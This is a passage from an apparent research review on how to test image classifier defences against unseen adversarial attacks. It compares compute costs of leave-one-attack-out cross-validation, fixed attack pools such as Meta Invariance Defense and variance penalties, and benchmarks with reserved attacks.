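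Their full attacker pool contains each of these attacks in two versions. The untargeted version pushes the model towards any wrong label, and the targeted version towards a chosen one. If the timings follow the same count, the smaller pool holds two attacks and the larger one four. Then

$$b + 2g = 1{,}350, \qquad b + 4g = 2{,}530,$$

which gives $g = 590$ and $b = 170$ seconds. The next table uses these values to price three cross-validations. Four attacks is the size of the pool. Seven is the number of attacks that Zhang and colleagues used in their main experiments, and twelve is the number if targeted and untargeted versions count separately. The ratios compare each design with the actual fixed pool of four attacks.

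| Design | Seconds per epoch | Ratio to the fixed pool | Days for 200 epochs |
|---|---|---|---|
| One training on four attacks | 2,530 | 1 | 5.9 |
| Four folds of three attacks | 7,760 | 3.1 | 18 |
| Seven folds of six attacks | 25,970 | 10.3 | 60 |
| Twelve folds of eleven attacks | 79,920 | 31.6 | 185 |

The objection therefore holds for the full list of attacks but is weak for a short one. The full list takes six months of computing for one defence on one small dataset, which is more than most researchers would accept, and Zhang and colleagues tested on eight datasets. The short list takes eighteen days, which is inconvenient but feasible. The fixed pool already took about 140 times as much computing as ordinary training, so a researcher who accepted that might have accepted three times as much again.

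The folds are independent, so they can also run at the same time. With four such machines, the four-fold version would finish in about four and a half days, sooner than the single training run on the full pool, because each fold trains on one attack fewer.

Comparing 20 hyperparameter settings, as Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz did for domain generalisation, would take 117 days with the fixed pool and about 360 with the four folds. To select a setting without using the test attack, the experimenter can hold out a second attack inside each fold. If the experimenter reuses trained models, as the DomainBed code does, every setting needs six trainings on two attacks each. Together these take 8,100 seconds per epoch, only 4% more than the plain folds, plus one retraining per fold at the end.

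### How far to trust the estimate

The values of $b$ and $g$ come from a line through two points, which always fits perfectly, so testing them requires a separate timing. Zhang and colleagues also timed a simpler method that trains on the pooled examples without imitation, and measured 2,300 seconds per epoch. In their timings of ordinary and adversarial training, one PGD attack adds 572 seconds to the basic 18, so four attacks should bring an epoch to 2,306 seconds. The close match gives some reassurance about the values and supports the assumption that the larger pool held four attacks. The same calculation predicts 168 seconds for handwritten digits, where the measured time was 160. For CIFAR-100, a version of CIFAR with 100 classes, it predicts about 3,830 seconds against a measured 3,200, so the estimate could easily be off by a fifth.

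The figures in the last column also assume 200 epochs of training, the period over which Zhang and colleagues plotted the size of their networks' weights. If 100 epochs were enough, those figures would all halve.

The weakest assumption is that every attack takes as long as PGD. FGSM is much faster and CW much slower. If the two versions of CW take eight times as long as PGD, as in the timings by Cinà and colleagues, and the two versions of FGSM take almost no time, the twelve folds would take about 370 days instead of 185. Even that estimate limits CW to the same number of passes as PGD, rather than its default of 10,000 steps.

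AutoAttack is one of the twelve attacks, so eleven of the twelve folds would have to train on it. Testing the faster of the two leaderboard models on 10,000 images took 114.6 hours. At that rate, a single epoch of attacking all 50,000 training images would take 24 days. No plausible saving would make AutoAttack usable in training, even though it would run faster on smaller models and on half-trained ones, which are easier to break. AutoAttack can therefore only be used as a held-out attack, which makes a complete rotation over all twelve attacks impossible with any reasonable amount of compute.

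But short rotations look much faster in newer timings. *FastAT Benchmark* (Pan and Yao, 2026) reports training ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with PGD for 100 epochs in 6,954 seconds, or about 70 seconds per epoch. That is about eight times faster than the 590 seconds above, although part of the gap may come from a different number of PGD steps. A cross-validation takes roughly one such run for every known attack in every fold. This estimate is slightly too high because it counts the base compute several times.

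| Design | Full PGD runs | CIFAR-10 | Tiny-ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four folds of three attacks | 12 | 23 hours | 4 days |
| Seven folds of six attacks | 42 | 3.4 days | 14 days |
| Twelve folds of eleven attacks | 132 | 10.6 days | 44 days |

Tiny-ImageNet has 200 classes and larger pictures, and one run on it took 28,575 seconds. These times are for plain adversarial training, without the additional components of Zhang and colleagues' method, and are again calculated as if every attack took as long as PGD. Even so, holding out each of four attacks in turn on small images now takes about a day. Computing time is now a good reason to avoid it only with large images, long lists of attacks or a wide search for hyperparameters.

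### Cheaper training

The most obvious way to shorten training is to replace the many steps of PGD with one. Plain FGSM training is fast but gives weak robustness. In Pan and Yao's comparison, it took 1,996 seconds and reached 37.3% accuracy against AutoAttack. Researchers have since improved single-step training, and the best methods now roughly match PGD.

| Training method | Time on CIFAR-10 (s) | Accuracy against AutoAttack (%) |
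|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 1,996 | 37.3 |
| N-FGSM, which adds random noise before the step | 1,941 | 47.8 |
| LIET, which removes label information during training | 2,605 | 50.0 |
| PGD with averaged weights | 7,027 | 50.5 |

On Tiny-ImageNet, LIET slightly outperformed PGD with averaged weights (19.9% against 19.8%) and took 40% as long. This saves considerable time for someone who only wants a robust model.

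Training on one-step versions of the attacks takes less computation, but it makes some of them nearly identical. With a single step, BIM and MIM are the same attack as FGSM, since MIM has no earlier gradients to add to the current one. PGD differs only in its random starting point. Every fold would therefore train on nearly the same examples. The reduction in computation is useful only when the known attacks differ in something other than their number of steps, such as the distance measure or the loss.

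Single-step training can also fail through catastrophic overfitting, in which a model suddenly loses nearly all its robustness during training while its clean accuracy stays high. Pan and Yao trained every method three times with different seeds. One single-step method, ELLE, averaged 32.5% against AutoAttack with a standard deviation of 25.3 points, which is what two runs near 47% and one near 3% would produce. The standard deviation for ordinary PGD training was 0.08 points. In a cross-validation with one run per fold, such a collapse would look like a failure to generalise to the held-out attack. Some test attacks might not reveal the collapse at all, since ELLE's accuracy against ten-step PGD varied by only 3.5 points. Single-step training therefore needs several seeds per fold and a strong test attack, which use up much of the compute it saves.

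Another option is to draw one known attack at random for each batch instead of applying all of them. An epoch then takes about $b + g$, however many attacks there are. Using Zhang and colleagues' figures, twelve folds would take 21 days instead of 185. But each attack would contribute an eleventh as many examples, so the models might need more epochs or end up less robust to the known attacks. A low held-out score could then be the result of too little training.

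Fine-tuning can shorten each fold. The experimenter trains one model, saves a checkpoint, and continues training briefly from it in each fold. But if the checkpoint was trained on all the attacks, each fold's test attack has leaked into its training, and a short period without that attack will not reliably erase what the model learned from it.

A checkpoint trained on PGD alone avoids this for every fold except the one that holds out PGD, which has to start from scratch. Suppose the checkpoint and the PGD fold each train for 200 epochs and the other folds for 20. With Zhang and colleagues' training times, a rotation over four attacks takes 7.6 days instead of 18, and one over twelve takes 34 days instead of 185.

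But the folds are no longer independent. All but one start from the same weights, already trained at length against PGD, so an unlucky checkpoint would affect nearly every score. The scores also describe a different training procedure. A model trained on PGD first and the other attacks later may behave differently from one trained on them together, and may even lose its robustness to PGD. Talluri describes continual robust training, a method by Dai and colleagues that updates a defence as new attacks appear and adds a penalty to help it stay robust to old ones. That method addresses the loss of robustness, but it does not establish that fine-tuned folds would give the same scores as full ones. The experimenter could check by training one or two folds both ways.

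Pretraining on unaltered images cannot leak an attack, and Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned a network pretrained this way for their largest dataset, ImageNet-1K. Such pretraining saves less compute, because ordinary training takes less than learning the attacks, which must still be done separately in every fold.

Holding out whole families reduces the number of folds instead. With $F$ families, each attack is missing from one fold and present in $F - 1$, so the cost is

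$$E\big(Fb + (F-1)G\big).$$

Twelve attacks in four families would take 51 days instead of 185. If the experimenter also kept only one attack from each family, the time would fall to 18 days, the same as for the four-attack rotation.

Holding out a whole family of attacks at a time is the only one of these ways to reduce the work that can make the test harder, because close relatives of the held-out attack no longer appear in training. The results are less detailed, however. There are only four folds to average, and a poor score for a family may have several explanations, since the model trained without any of its members. The scores also depend on how the experimenter chooses to group the attacks, and a different grouping would give different scores.

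### Cheaper tests

After single-step training, testing can take more compute than training. One AutoAttack evaluation on CIFAR-10 takes about 49 million passes for a model that classifies half of the images correctly under attack. Training the same model with FGSM for 100 epochs takes about 20 million. With many folds, a faster test attack then helps more than a faster training method.

The experimenter could often run just one part of AutoAttack. On the well-defended model in the earlier table, APGD with the second loss reduced accuracy to 67.78%, and the whole ensemble reduced it by only another 0.05 points while using five times as many passes. On another model that Pan and colleagues examined, the difference was 0.04 points.

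Their own attack needs even less computation. It starts from a PGD example and then aims at the most likely wrong labels in turn. For the first third of every 30 steps it may exceed the permitted change, which helps it get past points where an ordinary search would stall. It moves the image back within the limit before checking whether it fools the model, so every success is valid. On the same model it needed 104 forward and 62 backward passes per image and lowered accuracy to 67.55%, further than AutoAttack. Across the 105 defended models Pan and colleagues tested, their attack was stronger on 95 and used 38 times fewer forward passes and 16 times fewer backward passes on average. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) reports a smaller gain for another attack, BETA, which ran about five times faster than AutoAttack on leading models and estimated their robustness equally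 well.

These results come mainly from models already on a public leaderboard, and the RobustBench leaderboard excludes several kinds of defence that hinder gradient-based attacks without adding real robustness. A new defence may be one of these. Croce and colleagues describe a model whose designers had reported 52.4% robust accuracy. Square Attack, the slow part of AutoAttack, lowered its accuracy to 18.5%, more than ten points below what the gradient-based parts had achieved, and to 7.4% with 30 restarts. A fast attack that relies on gradients could have missed most of this drop. A sensible compromise is to use a fast attack in every fold and run Square Attack on a sample of images from each, since a large drop would show that the fast scores are unreliable.

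Some quick measures use no attacks. Talluri's testing software includes one by Song and colleagues, which estimates robustness from how well a network separates the classes internally and is about 30 times faster. Its ranking of models agreed with AutoAttack's at a rank correlation of at least 0.81, so it would put roughly one pair of models in ten in the wrong order. Song and colleagues validated it only on convolutional networks, the traditional design for images. More importantly, it gives one number per model and no score for any particular attack. It could help discard poor hyperparameter settings before the slower runs begin, but it cannot replace the test on the held-out attack.

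## Training once on a fixed pool of known attacks

Training on a fixed pool of attacks takes only one run. Designers train a model $\theta_P$ on the pool $P$, then report its robust accuracy $R(\theta_P, A)$ on each attack $A$ outside $P$. These scores all describe the same model, whereas leave-one-attack-out cross-validation trains a different model for each score. However, the fixed-pool scores all depend on a single choice of pool.

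### A hold-out simulated inside one training run

Zhang and colleagues combine a fixed pool with held-out attacks. The pool for their method, Meta Invariance Defense (MID), contains targeted and untargeted versions of PGD and MIM. FGSM, BIM, CW, AutoAttack and JSMA (which changes a small number of influential pixels) appear only in the test.

MID is a form of meta-learning, in which a model practises during training the kind of task it will face later. Here the task is to withstand an attack it has not trained on, so each iteration sets one attack aside:

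1. Choose three of the four attacks at random, make adversarial examples with them, and compute the model's loss, $L_{\text{train}}(\theta)$.
2. Take one gradient step of size $\alpha$ to reduce this loss. This gives a temporary model with parameters $\theta' = \theta - \alpha \nabla L_{\text{train}}(\theta)$.
3. Make adversarial examples with the fourth attack and compute the temporary model's loss on them, $L_{\text{test}}(\theta')$.
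4. Return to the original parameters $\theta$ and adjust them to reduce both losses together.

The combined loss is

$$L_{\text{all}} = L_{\text{train}}(\theta) + \beta \, L_{\text{test}}\big(\theta - \alpha \nabla L_{\text{train}}(\theta)\big),$$

where $\beta$ sets how much the fourth attack counts. The next iteration may set a different attack aside, so the finished model has trained on all four, and the simulated hold-out gives no score for an unseen attack. Its purpose is to change what the model learns. For a small step $\alpha$, the combined loss is approximately

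$$L_{\text{train}}(\theta) + \beta \, L_{\text{test}}(\theta) - \alpha\beta \, \nabla L_{\text{train}}(\theta) \cdot \nabla L_{\text{test}}(\theta).$$

Without the last term, this would be ordinary training on all four attacks. The last term lowers the loss when the two gradients point the same way, so it favours parameters where improving against three attacks also helps against the fourth.

$L_{\text{train}}$ and $L_{\text{test}}$ each have three parts. One is the usual classification error. The other two compare the defended network with an undefended "teacher" network trained to classify unaltered images and to reconstruct them from its internal features. The first of these penalises differences between the defended network's features for an adversarial image and the teacher's features for the original. The second turns the defended network's features back into an image, passes that image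 through the teacher, and compares the resulting features with the teacher's features for the original.

### Results on known and unseen attacks

The table compares the accuracy, in per cent, of MID and ordinary adversarial training on CIFAR-10. "Known" attacks are those in MID's pool.

| Test | Status for MID | Adversarial training | MID |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered images | | 63.24 | 64.48 |
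| PGD, untargeted | known | 57.70 | 69.88 |
| PGD, targeted | known | 53.22 | 66.47 |
| MIM, untargeted | known | 57.45 | 68.08 |
| MIM, targeted | known | 46.28 | 45.12 |
| FGSM, untargeted | unseen | 35.72 | 41.63 |
| FGSM, targeted | unseen | 35.77 | 45.09 |
| BIM, untargeted | unseen | 70.77 | 62.24 |
| BIM, targeted | unseen | 51.58 | 59.39 |
| CW, untargeted | unseen | 63.18 | 64.42 |
| CW, targeted | unseen | 62.69 | 64.48 |
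| AutoAttack | unseen | 50.88 | 53.29 |
| JSMA, targeted | unseen | 56.92 | 65.70 |

Zhang and colleagues report an average of 59.25% for MID and 54.26% for adversarial training, but these averages include the known attacks and the unaltered images. On the eight unseen attacks alone, MID averages 57.0% and adversarial training 53.4%. MID's advantage is less than four points on unseen attacks, compared with eight or nine on known ones.

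The test examples appear to come from the undefended teacher, so both columns probably overstate how well the models would withstand a direct attack. The comparison between the two models may still be fair, since both face the same kind of test.

Zhang and colleagues also trained versions of MID without some of its components. Adding the simulated hold-out to plain training on the same pool raised average accuracy on seven unseen attacks from 48.5% to 53.5% but barely changed accuracy on known attacks (59.9% to 60.1%), as expected from the design. About two thirds of the gain on unseen attacks came from targeted CW, where accuracy rose from 41.8% to 64.6%. The average gain on the other six was only two points. On CIFAR-100, the gain was 2.4 points on unseen attacks and 0.8 on known ones. Zhang and colleagues report one figure per setting and no variation between seeds, so differences this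 small could partly be due to chance.

They also tried larger teachers. With DenseNet201 as the teacher, the defended network's average rose from 61.6% to 68.3% on the known attacks but fell from 55.8% to 55.1% on the unseen ones. A designer who looked only at known attacks would have picked the larger teacher and gained nothing against new ones.

### How far the result depends on the pool

Zhang and colleagues trained another version of MID without the targeted attacks, leaving only untargeted PGD and MIM in the pool. Its CIFAR-10 accuracy on targeted attacks fell sharply.

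| Targeted attack | Full pool (%) | Pool without targeted attacks (%) |
|---|---|---|
| PGD | 66.47 | 25.01 |
| MIM | 45.12 | 20.99 |
| FGSM | 45.09 | 26.57 |
| BIM | 59.39 | 31.68 |
| CW | 64.48 | 42.09 |
| JSMA | 65.70 | 47.35 |

Some of the fall for PGD and MIM is unsurprising, because their targeted versions were in the full pool but not in the smaller one. The other four attacks were unseen both times, yet average accuracy on them still fell from 58.7% to 36.9%. The full-pool figures are from the white-box tests. With the black-box results as the baseline, the fall is 20 points. MID's good scores on unseen targeted attacks therefore depended heavily on having other targeted attacks in the pool. The smaller pool was also less varied, which may explain part of the loss.

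The effect differs between datasets. On handwritten digits, MID trained without targeted attacks still scored above 90% on five of the six targeted attacks, and only its accuracy on JSMA fell sharply, from 58.8% to 41.3%. On CIFAR-100, accuracy on targeted PGD fell from 38.7% to 24.6%, while accuracy on targeted CW and JSMA hardly changed.

Enlarging the pool also has a drawback. Zhang and colleagues added FGSM and then BIM to the pool, and tested on attacks still unseen. DDN, like the FAB part of AutoAttack, looks for the smallest change to an input that fools the model.

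| Pool | Unaltered images | AutoAttack | DDN | FAB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD and MIM | 64.48 | 53.29 | 54.71 | 55.37 |
| With FGSM | 60.71 | 53.88 | 58.58 | 59.40 |
| With FGSM and BIM | 58.42 | 54.00 | 58.46 | 59.41 |

Adding FGSM raised accuracy on DDN and FAB by about four points but lowered clean accuracy by nearly four. Adding BIM then lowered clean accuracy by another 2.3 points and improved robustness almost no further, perhaps because BIM is so similar to PGD. The paper also reports results on stAdv, an attack that shifts pixels slightly, but it gives two different scores for the original pool (50.41% and 64.61%), so any gain there is uncertain.

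The choice of test attacks can also make a defence look much safer than it is. MID's lowest score in the main CIFAR-10 table is 41.63%, but in a supplementary test it scored 16.31% against AdvDrop, which removes information from an image instead of adding noise. Ordinary adversarial training scored 12.58% against the same attack.

### Equalising the loss across known attacks

Ibrahim and colleagues also train once on a fixed pool, but instead of simulating a hold-out they discourage the model from doing much better against some known attacks than others. Their method comes from domain generalisation, where it is called variance risk extrapolation, or REx. It adds a penalty to the average loss:

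$$L_{\text{REx}}(\theta, \mathcal{D}) = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{D}|}\sum_{D \in \mathcal{D}} L_D(\theta) + \beta \, \mathrm{Var}_{D \in \mathcal{D}}\big[L_D(\theta)\big].$$

Here $\mathcal{D}$ is the set of known attacks and the unaltered images, $L_D(\theta)$ is the model's average loss under attack $D$, and $\beta$, usually 10, sets the strength of the variance penalty. Suppose the losses on two attacks are 1 and 3. Their average is 2 and their variance is 1. Losses of 2 and 2 have the same average but no variance, so their penalised loss is lower. The reasoning is that real attackers will shift towards whatever works, and a model with similar losses on all known attacks should suffer less from such a shift. Ibrahim and colleagues turn on the penalty only after ordinary training on the pool has levelled off.

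They used two pools, one containing PGD, DeepFool and CW, and the other containing PGD under three distance measures. They tested every model on attacks that neither pool contained, which were AutoAttack and stronger versions of PGD, DeepFool and CW. They also tested each model on the attacks found only in the other pool. In the table below, "together" means that an image counts as correct only if the model classifies it correctly under every attack in the set. The baselines train on the average loss over the pool, except for CIFAR-10 with the three forms of PGD, where the baseline is multi-steepest descent, which picks the most damaging of the three at every step of the attack.

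| Dataset and pool | Penalty | Unaltered images | Known attacks together | All attacks together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, PGD + DeepFool + CW | no | 99.0 | 63.2 | 3.4 |
| | yes | 90.0 | 63.4 | 25.9 |
| MNIST, three forms of PGD | no | 98.8 | 55.5 | 1.2 |
| | yes | 87.3 | 64.5 | 8.1 |
| CIFAR-10, PGD + DeepFool + CW | no | 80.0 | 14.5 | 14.2 |
| | yes | 76.8 | 29.2 | 23.5 |
| CIFAR-10, three forms of PGD | no | 78.6 | 45.8 | 16.5 |
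| | yes | 77.4 | 48.2 | 19.6 |

On MNIST's handwritten digits, the penalty raised accuracy on all attacks together from 3.4% to 25.9% with the more varied pool, but barely changed accuracy on the known attacks. An experimenter who tested only on known attacks would have seen little except a nine-point loss of accuracy on unaltered images, and would probably have rejected the method. On CIFAR-10, the penalty raised the best result from 16.9%, achieved by plain adversarial training on PGD, to 23.5%.

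Scores on known attacks are also a poor way to compare pools. On CIFAR-10, the penalised model trained on three forms of PGD scored 48.2% against its own pool and 19.6% against all attacks, while the one trained on PGD, DeepFool and CW scored 29.2% and 23.5%. The second pool was harder because it included CW, and training on it took about eight times as much computation. Ibrahim and colleagues tried to save time by using only one randomly chosen known attack per image, but robustness fell significantly.

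Many of the unseen attacks closely resemble the known ones. The stronger PGD on CIFAR-10, for example, is the same procedure with more steps and a limit of 12/255 instead of 8/255. Two other attacks, stAdv and RecolorAdv, which changes an image's colours, differ more from those in the pool. When the pool included CW, the penalty raised accuracy from 4.0% to 31.8% on stAdv and from 24.5% to 63.5% on RecolorAdv. These results are better evidence of generalisation than results on stronger versions of known attacks.

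The totals for all attacks also leave out one attack per dataset that Ibrahim and colleagues judged too strong. On MNIST this was PGD with a limit of 0.4 instead of 0.3, and on CIFAR-10 it was the stronger CW attack. The best penalised models scored 4.0% and 5.3% on these attacks, so including them would have reduced the totals from 25.9% and 23.5% to at most 4.0% and 5.3%. The totals are useful for comparing defences, but they are a poor guide to the damage an attacker could do without such limits.

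### Choosing when to stop

A designer with a fixed pool still has to decide when to stop training. Ibrahim and colleagues stop at the epoch with the highest validation accuracy against all the known attacks together. They do not use unseen attacks, because these represent future attacks that a designer could not have consulted. They made one small exception when two learning-rate schedules were almost tied, keeping the one that did better on the test set, though the differences were minor.

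This rule keeps the test fair, but the best stopping point for known attacks may be a bad one for others. In *MultiRobustBench*, for example, Dai, Mahloujifar and colleagues (2023) followed networks through adversarial training and found that the networks' average score over many attacks generally rose with more epochs, while their score on the worst attack fell. The cause was elastic attacks, which warp the image. On every other type of attack, the worst-case score improved as training went on. A designer without elastic attacks would have had no reason to stop earlier.

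### Benchmarks with reserved attacks

If designers each choose their own test attacks, their results are hard to compare, and they can leave out difficult attacks. Several benchmarks address this by reserving a common list of attacks for testing. These benchmarks also use fixed splits, since each model is trained once and then tested many times.

Kang, Sun and colleagues (2019), in *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries*, introduced ImageNet-UA, with six attacks that designers should not train on. One restricts the total change to an image, one warps it, one alters its compressed JPEG code, and the others add fog, snow or a textured pattern, each optimised to mislead the model. Some attacks are harder to withstand than others, so a low score need not mean that a model has failed to generalise. The benchmark therefore divides a model's accuracy by the best accuracy that Kang and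 colleagues could reach by training directly on the same attack:

$$\mathrm{UAR}(A) = 100 \times \frac{\sum_{k=1}^{6} \mathrm{Acc}(A, \epsilon_k)}{\sum_{k=1}^{6} \mathrm{ATA}(A, \epsilon_k)}.$$

Here $\mathrm{Acc}$ is the tested model's accuracy, $\mathrm{ATA}$ is the accuracy achieved by training on attack $A$ itself, and $\epsilon_1, \dots, \epsilon_6$ are six attack strengths. Calculating $\mathrm{ATA}$ takes many training runs, but Kang and colleagues published the values, so later users only have to run the tests. The overall score is the mean over the six attacks.

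Kang and colleagues trained 48 models, including some trained on $L_\infty$ attacks of increasing strength. Raising the training limit from 4 to 16 colour levels out of 255 improved the score against $L_\infty$ attacks from 72.1 to 89.1, but lowered the score on the reserved attacks from 42.3 to 37.5. Training on $L_2$ attacks raised the score on the reserved attacks to 50.7, from 14.0 for an undefended network. Training on both kinds of attack took twice as much computation as $L_2$ training and reached only 50.9. A larger pool therefore does not necessarily help, at least when its attacks are as similar as these.

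In 2023, Kaufmann, Kang and colleagues rewrote the paper with 19 attacks. They reserved eight for the final test and left the other eleven for tuning hyperparameters, so a designer can tune a defence on attacks outside the training pool without using the test attacks. This gives some of the benefit of holding out a second attack inside each fold, with much less computation. The new score averages the accuracies, without the division.

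The results again show that a model's resistance to the usual attacks is a poor predictor of its resistance to others. A ConvNeXt network trained on $L_\infty$ attacks scored 58.0% against such an attack and 22.3% on the eight reserved ones. DINOv2, a large image model without adversarial training, scored only 15.3% against the $L_\infty$ attack but 27.7% on the reserved ones. The models also differ in size and training data, so the comparison does not show that adversarial training is harmful. Scores also varied widely among the reserved attacks. A ResNet-50 network trained on $L_2$ attacks averaged 13.9%, with 39.7% on the JPEG attack and 0.3% on one that overlays coloured polygons.

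*MultiRobustBench*, the benchmark with 180 combinations of attack and strength, tests 16 published CIFAR-10 models that are already trained. It defines a "knowledge set" for each model, which contains all the attacks the designer may use in any decision about the model, including model selection. This is stricter than a rule about training data, because it would forbid training on PGD but choosing when to stop by accuracy on CW.

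The benchmark divides each model's accuracy by the accuracy of a small network trained directly on the attack, as Kang and colleagues did, and reports both the average and the minimum over all 180 combinations. The highest average was 67.76 out of 100, but the highest minimum was only 3.30. Every model did worse than random guessing on at least one combination. The best model also depends on whether the average or the minimum is used. The model with the highest average had trained on three distance measures, while the one with the highest minimum had trained on changes limited by how different the images look to people. The benchmark took 2,880 evaluations, and Dai, Mahloujifar and colleagues used only part of AutoAttack to save time.

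If the list of reserved attacks is public, nothing can stop designers from keeping the ideas that happen to score well against them, even if they never train on the attacks. The attacks then gradually stop being unseen in any useful sense, although the designers have followed the rules.

### Defences from 2025 and 2026

Recent defences mostly use a single split. *Generalist++* (2025), which also uses meta-learning, tests for generalisation on four sets of images with corruptions absent from training, such as blur and changed brightness. These corruptions aren't designed to fool the model, so they are a weaker test than an unseen attack. *Provable Adversarial Detection* (2026) trains a detector on FGSM-type and PGD examples and tests it on four other attacks.

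*The Unseen Adversaries* (2026) defends against adversarial patches, which are conspicuous stickers that change only part of an image. One experiment trains a classifier on a single patch and tests it on nine others. It uses the training patch that performed best, so the result is probably better than a typical patch would give. Training on each of the ten patches in turn and reporting every result would remove this doubt.

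Dai, Cianfarani and colleagues (2025), in *Adapting to Evolving Adversaries with Regularized Continual Robust Training*, describe continual robust training, in which the pool of known attacks grows over time. They train for 100 epochs on one attack, then fine-tune for 10 epochs each time an unseen attack arrives. The defender tolerates a higher loss for a limited period after a new attack appears than once the model has had time to adapt. In their main experiments, they use two sequences of four attacks and score the model on the worst case over the attacks known so far.

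The penalty in their method discourages large changes in the model's raw class scores under attack. It rests on a bound for the difference in average loss between any two attacks:

$$\mathcal{L}_1 - \mathcal{L}_2 \le M \cdot \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big(d_1(x_i) + d_2(x_i)\big) + D.$$

Here $d_1(x_i)$ and $d_2(x_i)$ are the furthest that attacks 1 and 2 can move the scores for image $x_i$, $M$ limits how quickly the loss can change with the scores, and $D$ is a statistical error that shrinks with more images. If attack 2 is known and attack 1 is unseen, training can reduce $d_2$, but the defender cannot measure $d_1$. So the bound explains why the penalty might help against new attacks, but doesn't guarantee that it will. In the experiments, the penalty raised accuracy against three attacks together by 5.48 points, though all three were known by the end of the sequence.

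### What a single split can establish

A single split is enough to show that a defence fails. MID's 16.31% on AdvDrop refutes any claim that MID resists unseen attacks in general. Because a single split tests only one model, it also allows the strictest kind of scoring, in which the model must withstand every attack on the same image. Leave-one-attack-out cross-validation cannot provide this because each fold trains a different model.

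A result from one fixed pool is much weaker evidence that a defence will succeed. Seven attacks give 21 possible pools of two, and MID's main results come from one of them. The choice of pool can matter more than the method. On MNIST, the penalty of Ibrahim and colleagues added 6.9 points with a pool of three forms of PGD, and replacing that pool with PGD, DeepFool and CW added another 17.8. The ranking of methods may be more stable than the scores, since the penalty helped with both pools on both datasets, but a researcher with only one pool cannot check this.

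A single split also cannot show which known attacks are responsible for the result. MID's robustness to targeted CW depended on targeted attacks in the pool, which Zhang and colleagues discovered only by removing those attacks and retraining. That took one extra training run, far fewer than a full rotation requires. Designers who cannot hold out each attack in turn could at least remove the known attacks most similar to those in the test, retrain, and report how far the scores fall.

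## A small cross-validation, and the problem of near-identical attacks

Zhang and colleagues tried leave-one-attack-out cross-validation once, in a small experiment outside their main results. They held out each of four untargeted attacks (PGD, MIM, BIM and FGSM) in turn and trained MID on the other three. The table gives clean accuracy and accuracy on the held-out attack, in per cent, with ordinary adversarial training as the baseline.

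| Dataset | Held-out attack | Baseline, clean | Baseline, attacked | MID, clean | MID, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | PGD | 98.70 | 97.23 | 99.18 | 99.14 |
| | MIM | 98.70 | 96.47 | 99.16 | 99.13 |
| | BIM | 98.70 | 93.94 | 99.23 | 99.19 |
| | FGSM | 98.70 | 90.99 | 99.08 | 95.46 |
| CIFAR-10 | PGD | 63.24 | 57.70 | 60.46 | 59.02 |
| | MIM | 63.24 | 57.45 | 59.16 | 60.72 |
| | BIM | 63.24 | 55.77 | 60.98 | 60.95 |
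| | FGSM | 63.24 | 35.72 | 58.11 | 69.56 |

MID did better on the held-out attack in all eight rows. Averaged over the folds, it scored 98.2% against 94.7% on MNIST and 62.6% against 51.7% on CIFAR-10. Zhang and colleagues conclude that MID also works under cross-validation, but they recommend a fixed pool instead. They advise against cross-validation only because training takes too long, but the table raises other problems.

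### A baseline that stays the same

The baseline has the same clean accuracy in every fold. Four models trained on different sets of attacks would rarely agree to two decimal places, so the baseline was apparently trained only once. Its other scores also suggest this. On MNIST, all four match the black-box scores in the paper's fixed-pool results, and on CIFAR-10, three of the four match the white-box scores.

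If so, nobody cross-validated the baseline. The paper attributes the baseline to Mądry and colleagues, whose method trains on PGD, so the PGD rows compare a baseline that was probably trained on PGD with a version of MID that was not. That makes MID's narrow lead on CIFAR-10 in those rows (59.0% against 57.7%) more impressive. But the table can't show whether MID generalises to a held-out attack better than adversarial training does, because only MID had an attack held out.

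The only score that doesn't match is the baseline's 55.77% on BIM, which is 70.77% in the main results. One of the two is probably a typo. The lower figure is more plausible, because it is close to the score on PGD, a nearly identical attack, and the higher one exceeds the model's clean accuracy. However, Zhang and colleagues used 70.77% for the average in their main table. If that figure is right, MID loses the BIM fold by ten points, and its average lead on CIFAR-10 shrinks from 10.9 points to 7.2.

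### An attack that made the model more accurate

The strangest result is in the last row. MID classified 58.11% of unaltered CIFAR-10 images correctly but 69.56% of FGSM examples, so the attack improved its accuracy by more than eleven points. With the fixed pool, where FGSM was also unseen, MID scored 41.63% on it. The FGSM fold accounts for most of MID's average lead on CIFAR-10. In the other three folds, the lead averages 3.3 points.

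Part of the explanation may be that Zhang and colleagues apparently made their test examples on the undefended teacher, although they also write that their white-box attacks target the defended model directly. Examples made on the teacher may do little harm to the defended model, which would fit the other three CIFAR-10 folds, where accuracy under attack is within 1.6 points of clean accuracy. But a harmless attack should leave accuracy near 58%, not raise it to 70%. Harmless examples also don't explain the 41.63%, because the fixed-pool tests presumably used the same kind.

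For accuracy to rise, the altered images have to be easier to classify than the originals. *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale* (2016) describes one way this can happen, called label leaking. FGSM uses the correct label to compute its gradient and moves every pixel in a single step, which produces a fairly predictable pattern. A model trained on such examples can learn to recognise the label from the pattern. The paper reports the effect on ImageNet in models trained and tested on FGSM, and it vanished when the attack was iterative or did not use the correct label. *Cascade Adversarial Machine Learning Regularized with a Unified Embedding* (2017) reports label leaking even without the correct labels, though this was also after training on one-step examples.

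In this fold, MID should have trained only on iterative attacks. Label leaking is therefore a good explanation only if FGSM examples entered the training set by mistake, or if the iterative examples carried a similar pattern. They could have carried one if Zhang and colleagues also generated their training examples on the teacher, because its weights never change, so the pattern would have stayed the same throughout training. The paper's default limit of 0.3 on the size of the changes was also large enough to allow such a pattern. It is nearly ten times the 8/255 that Ibrahim and colleagues used on CIFAR-10.

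A simpler possibility is a copying error. The paper also gives 69.56 as the CIFAR-10 score against PGD for a version of MID without one of its loss terms. With hundreds of such figures in the paper, this could easily be a coincidence. The published numbers can't settle the matter, but repeating the fold with FGSM examples made against the finished model probably would. In any case, *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale* advises against measuring robustness with attacks that use the correct label in this way, so FGSM was a poor choice for a test fold.

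### Four attacks with one rule

Even if every number were correct, the test would be easy. All four attacks follow the sign of the gradient, so the training set always contains attacks closely related to the one held out.

| Held-out attack | Closest relative in training | What is new in the test |
|---|---|---|
| PGD | BIM | a random starting point |
| BIM | PGD | no random starting point |
| MIM | BIM | a running sum of earlier gradients |
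| FGSM | BIM | one large step instead of several small ones |

Papers do not even use the names consistently. *An Empirical Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness under Transfer Learning* (2019) calls its iterative attack PGD, but its formula has no random start, which makes it BIM.

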